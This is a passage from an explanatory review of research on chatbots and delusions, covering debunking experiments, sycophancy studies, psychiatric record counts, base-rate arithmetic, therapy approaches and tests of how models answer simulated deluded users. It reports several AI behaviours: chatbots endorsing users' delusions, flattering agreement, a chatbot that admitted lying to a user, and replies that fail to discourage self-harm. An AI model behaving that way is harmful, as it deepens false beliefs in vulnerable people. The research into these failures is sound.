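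The website was also less successful than the experiments. Of the people Dollman analysed, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain. The most common pattern was to start and finish 100% certain. Some of these visitors were probably joking, and there was no control group. The website invites people to "test your beliefs against an AI", which might encourage them to treat keeping their beliefs as winning. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had written in 2024 that few entrenched believers were likely to seek out such a chatbot.

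A companion chatbot can reach people who would never visit a debunking website, because its users already talk to it every day and might mention a conspiracy theory in passing. People also seem willing to raise sensitive subjects with chatbots. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports three studies with 1,894 people, who on average were about half a standard deviation more comfortable or willing to share an emotional experience with an AI than with another person.

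Gentler presentation can also get people to look at evidence. Climate sceptics often avoid news that contains climate science. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics’ engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon used AI to reword headlines so that sceptics would expect less disagreement and fewer unpleasant feelings, which increased their engagement. PsyPost's *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* describes research in which conspiracy believers tended to trust chatbots that set out several points of view. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people trusted a chatbot less when it opposed their opinions than when it supported them or was balanced. A chatbot can apparently avoid putting people off without agreeing with them or claiming to love them.

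However, people may feel understood because a chatbot agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots about a personal matter. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one questioned their views, but all three had the same instructions about tone. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the one that agreed. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, whereas people who chose the one that questioned their views valued its objectivity.

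Another part of the study assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to none, and those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks. Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood from the start, and the feeling grew over time. They were also more inclined to act on its advice. This influence could help correct a false belief if the chatbot gave accurate advice about it, but the influence came from agreeing with users, and the study did not test what would happen if the chatbot stopped agreeing.

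Another option is for a friend to supply the rapport and a chatbot to supply the facts. In an interview published by To Vima, David Rand, who worked on the 2024 experiments, suggests that anyone trying to persuade a believer should open debunkbot.com on their phone and have the believer talk to it there and then. The friend gets the believer to take part, and the chatbot answers each piece of the believer's evidence, which most friends could not do from memory. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would not require the believer to become attached to a machine.

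### Whether companions would correct their users

D3 is the least certain of the three premises. In every successful debunking experiment, researchers told the chatbot to argue against the belief. A companion's user has given no such instruction and may want the chatbot to support the belief. Rapport did not help to correct Allan Brooks's false belief, though his is only one case. His companion, Lawrence, kept reassuring him about his discovery, and he came to doubt it only after talking to Gemini, with which he had no history.

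Two recent general assistants, GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, resisted false beliefs better than most of the models tested alongside them, so people who use such assistants as companions may already receive some correction. However, these tests lasted only a few messages, so they do not show how a model behaves after months of affectionate conversation. There is little comparable evidence on dedicated companion apps.

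Companies also have a commercial reason to be cautious about making chatbots challenge users. Customer complaints led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, and a company that sells companionship might face a stronger reaction if it made this change. However, participants in the four-week British trial stayed attached to chatbots they had come to like less, so some users might tolerate disagreement from a companion they were used to.

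### How therapists approach delusions

Therapists have much more experience than chatbot developers in using a relationship to examine a false belief. Directly contradicting a patient's delusion often fails. The patient has usually heard the objection before and may conclude that the therapist is naive or part of the plot. Agreeing with the delusion is no better. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* says that treatment needs both support and gentle confrontation, and that clinicians should not collude with delusions.

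In cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis, the therapist builds an alliance with the patient before examining the delusional belief. In an alliance, the patient trusts the therapist and they agree on what they are trying to achieve. They might start with a problem the patient wants help with, such as sleep or fear, and leave the truth of the belief for later. The therapist then asks how the patient came to the belief and what else might explain the same events. Finally, they may agree on a way to test it. A man who thinks his neighbours are poisoning his water could predict how he would feel after drinking from sealed bottles for a week, then try it and compare.

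Rapport therefore has a different purpose in therapy than in the debunking experiments. A survey participant only has to read one message, whereas a frightened patient has to return for months and try things that feel dangerous. According to the same commentary, a stronger alliance is associated with better results in psychotherapy. Some of that association may arise because patients who are getting better have more reason to like their therapist.

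In 2021, Daniel Freeman's group at Oxford published a trial of 130 patients whose persecutory delusions had persisted despite treatment. Half received a cognitive therapy called Feeling Safe, and half received befriending, in which the same therapists gave them regular, supportive conversation. Feeling Safe reduced conviction in the delusion more than befriending did. This suggests that a good relationship, even with a human, is not enough by itself, and that patients also need to learn something that changes the belief.

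### Chatbots and patients with delusions

No published trial appears to have tested whether a chatbot can reduce delusions by discussing them. None of the seven articles on AI psychosis in the review by Diel and colleagues was a trial with patients. Six were conceptual papers, and one used simulated users.

*A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* (Stefaniak, Gabor-Siatkowska and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to this question. It tested a talking virtual therapist called Terabot with 35 schizophrenia patients in a Warsaw hospital, excluding anyone in an acute psychotic crisis. Terabot helped patients practise managing anger, shame and fear, but was not used to change their delusions. Patients found it clear and liked its relaxation exercises, but rated its empathy as only moderate, and some complained that it was rigid and froze. The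 study shows that stable patients will accept such a program, but it had no control group, so it does not show whether the program helps them.

Other technology has gone further. Stefaniak and colleagues cite trials of gameChange, a virtual reality therapy in which patients practise being in everyday places that frighten them. It reduced persecutory delusions as well as avoidance, especially in the patients who had been most anxious. These patients could learn from experience that nothing terrible happened, without anyone having to argue them out of their beliefs. *Efficacy of a 6-month supported online programme (Feeling Safer)* (Freeman, Emsley and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of an online treatment for persecutory delusions. The treatment is not a chatbot either, but the trial should help to show how much of such a therapy can happen online.

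### Why the conspiracy results may not carry over

The debunking experiments show that people who are very sure of a belief can still respond to evidence. Participants in *Just the Facts* started with an average confidence of about 81 out of 100, and even the most confident fifth became less sure. But people who respond to evidence in this way do not have delusions, so these results are a poor guide to how patients with delusions would respond.

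Personal importance may be a bigger obstacle than certainty. In the 2024 experiments, belief fell by only about 6 points among people who said their theory was extremely important to them. Ballot and colleagues note that the most common topic in those experiments was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which affects few people's lives today. A person who believes that his neighbours are trying to kill him has far more at stake, and giving up the belief may mean accepting that he is ill.

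The chatbot would also have less evidence to cite, because it has no independent information about this man's neighbours. It could still point out gaps in his reasoning. This might help, because chatbots lowered belief in theories about recent events without a large body of evidence. But those events were public, so the chatbot did not depend on the believer for every fact about them.

Finally, a person can fit the correction into the delusion, as Eugene Torres did when ChatGPT admitted lying to him. The software developer who believed that her husband was secretly writing her chatbot's messages might have done the same. If the chatbot had told her that he was not involved, she could have read it as his denial.

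## How many people are affected and which way the cause runs

Nobody knows how many people have had delusions that a chatbot caused or worsened. Researchers have counted patients whose doctors mentioned a chatbot in their notes, and OpenAI has estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis or mania. These figures have different denominators, and none of them shows how many of these people would have become ill without a chatbot.

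### Chatbots in psychiatric records

Østergaard's group searched the records of 53,974 patients who had contact with psychiatric services in central Denmark between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of these patients. The possible harm involved delusions in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 and eating disorders in 5. The rest had other problems, including mania and compulsive checking.

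The 38 patients are 0.07% of those whose records the group searched, and the 11 with delusions are 0.02%. Both figures are probably far too low. Only 0.2% of the patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot, whereas surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* suggest that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health. The Danish staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they must have missed most of their patients' use. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls the 38 cases "the tip of the iceberg". He also attributes part of the rise in notes about chatbots to staff becoming more aware of the technology.

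The same notes probably overstate how risky chatbots are for the patients who use them, because a doctor has more reason to record that a chatbot told a patient to stop eating than that it helped with a shopping list. Even so, the notes described 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 using them for practical tasks. The group also defined harm broadly, including patients whose delusions were about a chatbot even if no chatbot had encouraged them.

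The largest study of this kind comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and sorted the relevant cases into three groups:

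| | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | Delusion involving AI, no chatbot use recorded | Neutral chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 28 | 17 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 61% | 29% | 18% |
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| Male | 68% | 50% | 88% |
| Previous psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 79% | 82% |
| History of psychiatric medication | 89% | 86% | 94% |

The 28 patients whose chatbot use seemed to worsen their psychosis make up 0.013% of the mental health patients, or about one in 7,700. The Danish figure for delusions was about one in 4,900. The two rates are similar, but both depend on what patients happened to mention and doctors wrote down.

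Of these 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, including at least 14 of the 17 (61%) who were in a first psychotic episode. Some of them may have received their first drugs for the episode itself, but others had probably been treated for depression, anxiety or another condition. The high share of first episodes therefore doesn't show that chatbots made healthy people psychotic.

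The higher share of first episodes might also reflect how doctors take notes. They tend to ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic, so they may be more likely to hear about a chatbot. A patient who has had schizophrenia for twenty years visits the same clinic often, which gives staff more chances to record harmless uses of ChatGPT, such as finding recipes. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, but it comes from 73 patients at one hospital.

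### OpenAI's estimate and the Human Line Project

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* gives a figure of 800 million weekly users, of which 0.07% is 560,000 people.

Many of the 560,000 ChatGPT users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a week would be unwell even if they didn't use it. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 2.7 million of them would have schizophrenia, so 560,000 users could show these signs in a week even if ChatGPT harmed no one.

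Diel and colleagues note that OpenAI's figures come from its own classifiers, which are programs that label conversations. When a condition is this rare, small classification errors can greatly distort estimates of how many people have it. A classifier that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would flag about 400,000 people a week. It might also miss people whose delusions sound like ordinary suspicion.

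Comparing Bergson and colleagues' 0.013% with OpenAI's 0.07% means little, although they write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's. OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms in one week, from any cause. Bergson and colleagues' count covered more than three years and included only patients whose doctors had recorded that a chatbot made them worse.

The Human Line Project, which helped Moore and colleagues find participants, keeps a count of cases, but the count can't be turned into a rate because the size of the population it comes from is unknown. A rise in the count could mean that more people are being harmed or only that more people have heard of the organisation.

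### How many cases chance would produce

Some people will develop psychosis while using a chatbot even if chatbots have no effect on it. NIH's *Development and validation of an electronic health record prediction tool* (2020) gives a figure of about 100,000 first episodes a year among American adolescents and young adults. The population of the United States was then about 331 million, so the annual rate was:

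100,000 ÷ 331 million ≈ 0.0003, or 30 first episodes per 100,000 people

If the same rate applied to ChatGPT's weekly users, the number of first episodes among them each year would be:

0.0003 × 800 million ≈ 240,000

About 240,000 users would therefore have a first psychotic episode each year by coincidence. This figure is rough because rates differ between countries and ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the population. It also leaves out first episodes in older adults, which lowers it. If the true rate were half as high, there would still be 120,000 such cases a year.

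Most of those people would be occasional users, whereas the reported cases usually involve heavy use. In a survey of young American adults discussed below, 13.4% of those who had used chatbots did so several times a day. If the same share applied to ChatGPT worldwide, it would have about 107 million heavy users. By chance, about 32,000 of them would have a first episode each year, and about 2,700 would have one in their first month of heavy use. So although a first episode within weeks of starting heavy use is suggestive in a single patient, chance alone would produce far more than a few dozen such patients.

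Roughly 9% of American adult internet users in the Elon University survey consider a chatbot a friend, which is a more relevant share for companionship. If that share held for the 100,000 young Americans who have a first episode of psychosis each year, about 9,000 of them would have a chatbot friend by coincidence.

A real effect could easily go unnoticed. If having a chatbot friend raised the risk of a first episode by half, the 9,000 would become 13,500, and the national total would rise from 100,000 to 104,500. No psychiatrist would notice an increase of 4.5% in an ordinary clinic. Torous says in Harvard Gazette that he never saw the expected wave of patients. That is good evidence against a very large effect, but an effect too small for him to notice could still harm thousands of people a year.

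The calculation covers only how often psychosis and chatbot use coincide. It doesn't account for the chat logs in which ChatGPT told people their delusions were true, or show whether those replies made anyone worse.

### Four explanations

There are four main ways to explain why psychosis and heavy chatbot use occur together. Each predicts something different:

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Evidence so far |
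|---|---|---|
| The chatbot causes the belief | Healthy people become ill after heavy use begins, and first episodes become more common overall | A few patients fit, but nobody has shown an overall rise |
| The chatbot worsens an existing belief | Patients who use agreeable chatbots do worse than similar patients who do not, and improve when they stop | Doctors describe worsening, but have not compared outcomes |
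| Illness drives heavy use | Use increases after the first symptoms | People with more symptoms use chatbots more, but the order is unclear |
| The chatbot supplies only the content | More delusions involve AI, even among people who do not use it, while the number of psychotic episodes stays the same | Some patients with AI delusions have no recorded chatbot use |

More than one explanation can apply to the same person. Someone in the early stages of psychosis might start using a chatbot all night because of the illness, and the chatbot's replies might then make the illness worse.

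**The chatbot causes the belief.** Bergson and colleagues sorted the 28 patients by the roles that Torous and his co-authors proposed, and judged the chatbot a catalyst in only three. The clearest individual example is the Danish student described in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026). To show that chatbots cause many cases, researchers would need to find more first episodes than the earlier trend predicted, and neither the Danish nor the Tennessee study measured that.

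Vanderbilt's clinicians started their study because they were seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). This is compatible with Torous's seemingly different experience in Boston, because the number of patients who mention AI can rise without any rise in the number who are psychotic.

**The chatbot worsens an existing belief.** Bergson and colleagues judged the chatbot an amplifier in 18 of the 28 cases, but this is weaker support for this explanation than it looks. They had already defined the group as patients whose chatbot use worsened their psychosis, so most were likely to be classed as amplifier cases. They also had no category for heavy use as a symptom of the illness. A patient whose mania caused the all-night conversations would have had to go into another category or into none,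 as one patient did.

The timing of the cases offers some support. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of the 28 came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, the model best known for sycophancy. The months after the release made up 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in them. But many more people were using chatbots by then, and doctors had heard more about the problem. Either change could have produced the same increase even with a less sycophantic model.

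**Illness drives heavy use.** Buck and Maheux (2026), in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 online in July 2025. The final sample of 952 people completed a questionnaire about early signs of psychosis, such as unusual experiences, and how distressing these were. About 28% screened positive for elevated risk, though most people who screen positive never develop a psychotic disorder.

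People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried a chatbot, but they used chatbots more often. Among those who had tried one, 22% of the elevated-risk group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 10% of the low-risk group. Elevated-risk users were also about twice as likely to start six or more conversations on a day of use (18% compared with 9.5%). The paper's abstract also lists longer sessions, but that difference was not statistically significant in the results.

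Buck and Maheux measured symptoms and chatbot use at the same time, so this pattern could mean either that symptoms make people use chatbots more or that heavy use produces symptoms. Between 13% and 31% of the elevated-risk group agreed with each statement about delusion-like experiences involving AI, such as using it in ways that reinforced paranoid or grandiose beliefs. But people who already had such beliefs would be more likely to agree, whatever the chatbot had written.

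Studies that measure people more than once can at least establish whether the chatbot use or the symptoms came first. In *Generative artificial intelligence addiction is prospectively associated with psychotic-like experiences*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that addiction to generative AI was associated with later psychotic-like experiences. This favours the view that chatbots have some effect over the view that illness explains everything. But a third factor, such as growing isolation, could cause the addiction first and the experiences later. Psychotic-like experiences are also much milder and more common than psychosis. Mehta and colleagues found influence in both directions in chat logs, but all their participants had already come to harm.

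**The chatbot supplies only the content of the delusion.** In the Vanderbilt records, 28 patients had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use, the same number as those whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. People can evidently form delusions about AI without talking to it, as they once did about radio. Some of these 28 patients may have used a chatbot without telling their doctors, so the true number of non-users is probably lower.

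Hudon and Pagé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, examined 29 decisions by Quebec courts and tribunals. Each concerned someone with a psychotic disorder whose delusions involved AI or related technology, such as algorithms or electronic surveillance. AI was the organising idea of the delusion in 15 cases, for example because the person believed AI controlled his actions, and a minor element in the other 14.

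Violence towards others had occurred in 12 of the 15 cases in which AI was central and in 8 of the other 14. This difference could easily be due to chance. Hudon and Pagé conclude that delusions about AI are not a new cause of violence. Their results fit the view that AI mainly supplies the content of delusions, although 29 cases are too few to rule out a substantial effect on violence.

People with central AI delusions were much more likely to connect their violence to AI (9 of 15, compared with 2 of 14). But this is partly true by definition, because using AI to justify one's behaviour was one of the criteria for classifying a delusion as central. The overall rate of violence, 69%, also can't be applied to other patients, because Hudon and Pagé included only decisions that considered matters such as dangerousness, detention or compulsory treatment. They selected cases by what the delusion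 was about, so their study doesn't show how many of these people had ever talked to a chatbot.

### What a comparison group would add

Suppose a hospital finds that 40% of its first-episode patients used a chatbot every day in the year before they became ill. That figure is impossible to interpret alone. If 40% of healthy people of the same age and background did so too, daily use would have no association with psychosis. If only 20% of them did, the odds of daily use would be about 2.7 times as high among the patients:

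(0.40 ÷ 0.60) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 2.7

A case count provides only the patient figures for this calculation. The figures for healthy people must cover the same period because chatbot use has grown so fast. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* notes that estimates of such use are largely absent for clinical populations, so both sets of figures are currently uncertain.

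Bergson and colleagues did have comparison groups, but everyone in them had a psychotic disorder. Their study can therefore show how psychotic patients who had trouble with chatbots differ from other psychotic patients, but not whether using a chatbot makes people more likely to become psychotic.

An association between chatbot use and delusions would still leave it uncertain which caused the other. NIH reports that treatment for a first episode of psychosis in the United States is often delayed by one to three years. A patient who first saw a doctor in 2024 might have had symptoms since 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Researchers would therefore need to compare chatbot use before the first symptoms rather than before the first appointment. Chat logs could help because their dates are more reliable than a patient's memory of when changes such as staying up late began.

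GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o for most ChatGPT users in August 2025. If GPT-4o had been causing or worsening many cases, hospitals should then have seen fewer new cases among ChatGPT users and about the same number as before among users of other chatbots. Patients who were only incorporating AI into their existing delusions would have had little reason to stop doing so when the model changed.

Testing whether chatbots worsen existing psychosis could be easier, because researchers could reduce the supposed harm instead of creating it. They could randomly assign patients who already use a chatbot heavily either to get help cutting down or to continue as usual, with both groups receiving normal treatment. If those who cut down had fewer relapses or became less certain of their delusions, that would be good evidence that the chatbot had been making things worse. Better sleep might explain some of the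 benefit, so the researchers would need to measure sleep too.

### Who appears most at risk

The evidence of risk is strongest for people who already have some psychotic symptoms or are in a first episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers on the Vanderbilt study, told Psychiatric News that early psychosis is confusing and that these patients are "hungry for answers". A chatbot offers them an explanation at any hour, and they may still have enough doubt to be influenced by it. This is plausible and consistent with the survey of young adults, but one small hospital study and one online survey are limited evidence.

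People with a psychiatric history are often said to be more vulnerable, but neither hospital records nor news reports can show how much that history raises the risk. People with a psychiatric history make up most of the cases in hospital records, but they also make up nearly all the patients in those records. In the Vanderbilt data, patients whose chatbot use seemed harmful were no more likely to have had earlier treatment than those who used chatbots harmlessly. News reports have the opposite bias, because a healthy person losing touch with reality is a more surprising story than a patient relapsing.

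Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin (2026), in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, reviewed what they call 35 reported instances and list psychiatric history, drug use, poor sleep and prolonged chatbot use as common factors. The 35 are sources rather than patients, and they include opinion papers, a survey of students and the Danish study of 38 people. One source describes a man who became paranoid after poisoning himself with sodium bromide, which he had used in place of table salt because of chatbot misinformation. Drug use and poor sleep can each cause psychosis alone, so finding them in many cases does not show that they make chatbots more dangerous.

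Youth is a weaker risk factor than the case reports suggest. The 38 Danish patients had a median age of 28, the same as all 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot and close to the median of 27 for the whole psychiatric service. Men made up 61% of the harmed patients and 49% of those with any mention of a chatbot, a difference of only four or five people. At Vanderbilt, men made up a smaller share of the patients who were harmed than of those who used chatbots without harm.

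The evidence on emotional support comes mainly from Buck and Maheux. Using chatbots for emotional support correlated more strongly with psychosis-risk scores (0.33) than using them for romance or sex (0.23), task automation (0.15) or learning (0.14). People at elevated risk had about three times the odds of regarding a chatbot as a therapist and were also more likely to see one as a friend, companion or romantic partner.

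These are correlations, and they are hard to interpret because a person's questionnaire score depends partly on how much their experiences distress them, and distressed people tend to look for comfort. Buck and Maheux did not adjust for depression or loneliness, so the results may be weak evidence about psychosis in particular. They do suggest that many people who use chatbots for support could be harmed if a chatbot endorsed a delusion. This would matter even if, contrary to R3, warmth added nothing to the effect of the endorsement.

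### Conspiracy beliefs in the population

None of these population studies measured belief in conspiracy theories, and it was not one of the five categories in the review by Diel and colleagues. Hospital records would be a poor source of data on such beliefs, since most people who believe a conspiracy theory have no reason to tell a doctor.

Researchers could instead survey the same large sample of people several times, asking which chatbots they use, how they use them and how certain they are of particular theories. They would have to allow for the possibility that distrustful people choose different chatbots or avoid them. The average change across all users could also be misleading. Most chatbots in the audit by FitzGerald and colleagues countered the theories that casual users asked about, while GPT-4o encouraged a simulated believer over twenty turns. If real users had similar experiences,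 chatbots could make many people slightly more sceptical and a few much more certain, and the average might hardly move.

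## How a supportive chatbot should answer a false belief

Suppose a man who lives alone writes to a chatbot late at night. He says that the people upstairs are monitoring his flat, because they go quiet whenever he does, and that only the chatbot understands him.

The chatbot could endorse the belief: "You're right to trust your instincts. They've learned your routine." It could flatly contradict him: "Nobody is monitoring your flat. That's paranoia." Or it could write something more careful:

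> That sounds frightening, and it must be hard to relax at home. I can't see or hear your building, so I can't tell you that they're monitoring you. Could anything else explain why they go quiet? I'm glad you told me, but I don't want you to deal with this alone. Is there a relative, a friend or a doctor you could talk to tomorrow?

If the chatbot flatly contradicts him, he could stop trusting it, just as a patient can stop trusting a therapist who does the same. The chatbot would also be going beyond its evidence, since some people do spy on their neighbours and it has no information about his.

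### How much support the careful reply has

The best-supported approach is to acknowledge the person's fear without confirming the belief. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) summarises clinical guidance that recommends "non-collusive empathy", which means recognising what the person is going through without agreeing with the delusion, then turning to coping, safety and professional help.

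They also tested six chatbots on 30 invented users, based on 40 reported cases and played by a language model. Each user had two equally distressed versions, only one of which was deluded. When the user was deluded, chatbots that accepted the user's premises for more replies in a row tended to suggest outside help less often (a correlation of −0.44). When the user was only distressed, they tended to suggest it slightly more often (0.26). Long runs of emotional validation went with fewer suggestions of help in both versions. These results support treating the feeling and the belief separately, but they also suggest that a chatbot can comfort someone for too long without moving on to help. The delusions concerned sentient AI, dependence on a chatbot and spiritual missions, not persecution, so the evidence applies only indirectly to the man and his neighbours.

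Asking about other explanations has the weakest support, because clinical advice on it conflicts. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) consulted three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists and drew up seven criteria for judging replies to people with psychosis. Under these criteria, a reply is unsafe if it questions the delusion, asks more about it or encourages the user to keep talking. They reason that a challenged user may look for more evidence to justify the belief. But they also cite a therapists' manual that recommends offering alternative explanations and encouraging patients to re-evaluate their beliefs.

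The difference may lie in the setting. A therapist who suggests another explanation can see how the patient reacts and will usually meet him again, while a chatbot has only what the user types. The wording probably matters too. A chatbot that asks "What else might explain the quiet?" gives the user room to doubt his belief, but one that asks "What else have you noticed?" prompts him for more evidence that he is right. That distinction is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on people with delusions.

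A chatbot should be especially careful about suggesting experiments to test a false belief. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, asked GPT-5.2 for ways to test whether reality is a simulation. It rejected the idea but offered perceptual tests. In therapy, a clinician helps to plan such a test and interpret the result. A man who followed a chatbot's suggestion to fall silent at random hours and see whether his neighbours did the same would have to interpret the result alone.

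Clinicians broadly support suggesting that the user contact someone they trust, and Reese and colleagues list failing to suggest professional help as a fault. A relative can also visit and listen for the noises, which a chatbot can't do. But this support is based on clinicians' judgement, and the tests used simulated users or old transcripts, so they cannot show whether a real user would contact anyone. A man who says that only the chatbot understands him may have no relative or friend to call, so a doctor or a helpline may be a more realistic suggestion for him.

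### Training against sycophancy

Aquilina and colleagues propose that developers reward chatbots during training for comforting the user without endorsing the belief, rather than for agreeing. They suspect that such differences in training explain the large gap between models in their test. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed a delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies to deluded users, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller open models.

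When asked to rate the user's distress late in the conversation, all the models nearly always rated it at least moderate, whether or not the user was deluded, so the weaker models did not fail by overlooking it. When users talked of harming themselves or others, OLMo-3-7B, one of the small models, suggested help in only 8% of its replies to deluded users, compared with 37% of its replies to users who were not deluded.

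Instructions can partly make up for weak training. Four open models endorsed delusions less when told to check for a delusion and then plan a suitable reply, but not when told to assess the user's distress before replying. However, OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged delusions in 62% of messages that contained none. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) also report a benefit from this kind of check in *AI Psychosis: Does Conversational AI Amplify Delusion-Related Language?*, where giving the chatbot a running score of how delusional the user's language was substantially slowed the growth of such language.

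The main drawback of challenging apparent delusions is that some of the beliefs are true. A tenant whose landlord really has hidden a camera needs advice about evidence and the police, and a chatbot that treats the claim as a delusion may not give it. A firm answer can also seem cold. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more dismissive of users' feelings than GPT-5.5 in sample conversations, though human raters agreed poorly about what counted as dismissive.

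### Claims of sentience and love

If the chatbot tells the lonely man that it loves him, it gives him a reason to prefer it to other people and apparent evidence that machines are conscious. A developer can train a model not to make such claims. GPT-5.2 almost never made misleading claims about itself in the tests by Nicholls and colleagues. When the user declared his love, it told him that the connection he wanted deserved people who could return it.

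When the same declaration of love came with no earlier conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that it could not give a confident yes or no about whether it felt the same way. Anthropic's published principles for Claude allow it to acknowledge uncertainty about consciousness. That is a reasonable position in philosophy, but someone in love could hear it as a shy yes. After 50 turns of delusional conversation, Claude was much firmer and described itself as a mirror of the user's ideas.

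If chatbots could not claim to feel affection, people who value the bond would lose something, and most of them are not deluded. A chatbot might keep much of what they value by being affectionate without claiming to feel affection. Human raters gave GPT-4o, which often endorsed the delusion, the lowest warmth score of the five models in this test. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely endorsed the delusion, and its longest conversations received the highest warmth score in the study. The test used the original May 2024 release of GPT-4o, from before OpenAI made the model more sycophantic, so the comparison is weak evidence about the version people later mourned.

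### Memory and session length

Endorsing a false belief makes a chatbot more likely to do so again, so removing the earlier messages from what it can use should help. Early systems did this unintentionally in long conversations because they could use only a limited amount of text. The first ChatGPT could use about 3,000 words of a conversation, while some recent models can use hundreds of thousands, and several also store details between conversations.

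In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of conversation length. They took real conversations from people who said chatbots had harmed them and had current models write the next reply. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies, and in 41.1% when it was given 350 more of the preceding messages. This result supports limiting how much a chatbot carries forward, but the test did not include the memory features of real products. Kirgis and colleagues did not test memory either, because their audit used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep each conversation separate.

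Limits on session length address both sleep loss and the buildup of text in a long conversation. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend reminding users to take breaks and go to sleep when use becomes intense, and OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. It is unknown whether such reminders prevent or shorten delusional episodes, and a manic user may dismiss them.

Erasing a chatbot's memory also has a drawback, because a long history can contain warning signs. In Nicholls and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 reminded the user that he had called it the only part of reality he was certain of, and told him this was a sign of over-reliance. A chatbot that forgot everything overnight would have treated his next message as idle philosophy. A better design might keep a record of warning signs but discard the story the user and chatbot had built together, although nobody seems to have tested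 this.

A strict time limit could also cut someone off at the worst moment. In a 30-day test reported in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation rather than answer the final message from an increasingly psychotic user. Anthropic had introduced that ability for the model's welfare, not the user's. A sudden ending could feel like abandonment to someone who believes that only the chatbot understands them.

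### Staying firm in long conversations

Nicholls and colleagues tested firmness with a 116-turn conversation in which a researcher played Lee, a withdrawn and depressed man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. They gave five models none of this history, the first 50 turns or all of it, and then sent the same prompts, such as a plan to stop psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as validating the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as referring Lee to other people:

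| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |

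The safer models became more careful because the history gave them more signs that Lee was ill. This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.4 did worse when more messages preceded the user's, but the two tests covered different ranges. Nicholls and colleagues compared no history with 50 turns, whereas Moore and colleagues started with up to 20 messages and added hundreds. Some history may help a model recognise a delusion, while a much longer history may lead it to go along with one. Consistent with this, Claude's safety score fell from 2.79 to 2.47 between 50 and 116 turns.

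Gemini 3 Pro's failures show why concern for the user is not enough. It urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but said this would protect his ability to catalogue "glitches" in the simulation. A chatbot would make the same mistake if it advised the man with the neighbours not to confront them because that would alert them. This might prevent a fight tonight, but it would confirm his belief that they are watching him.

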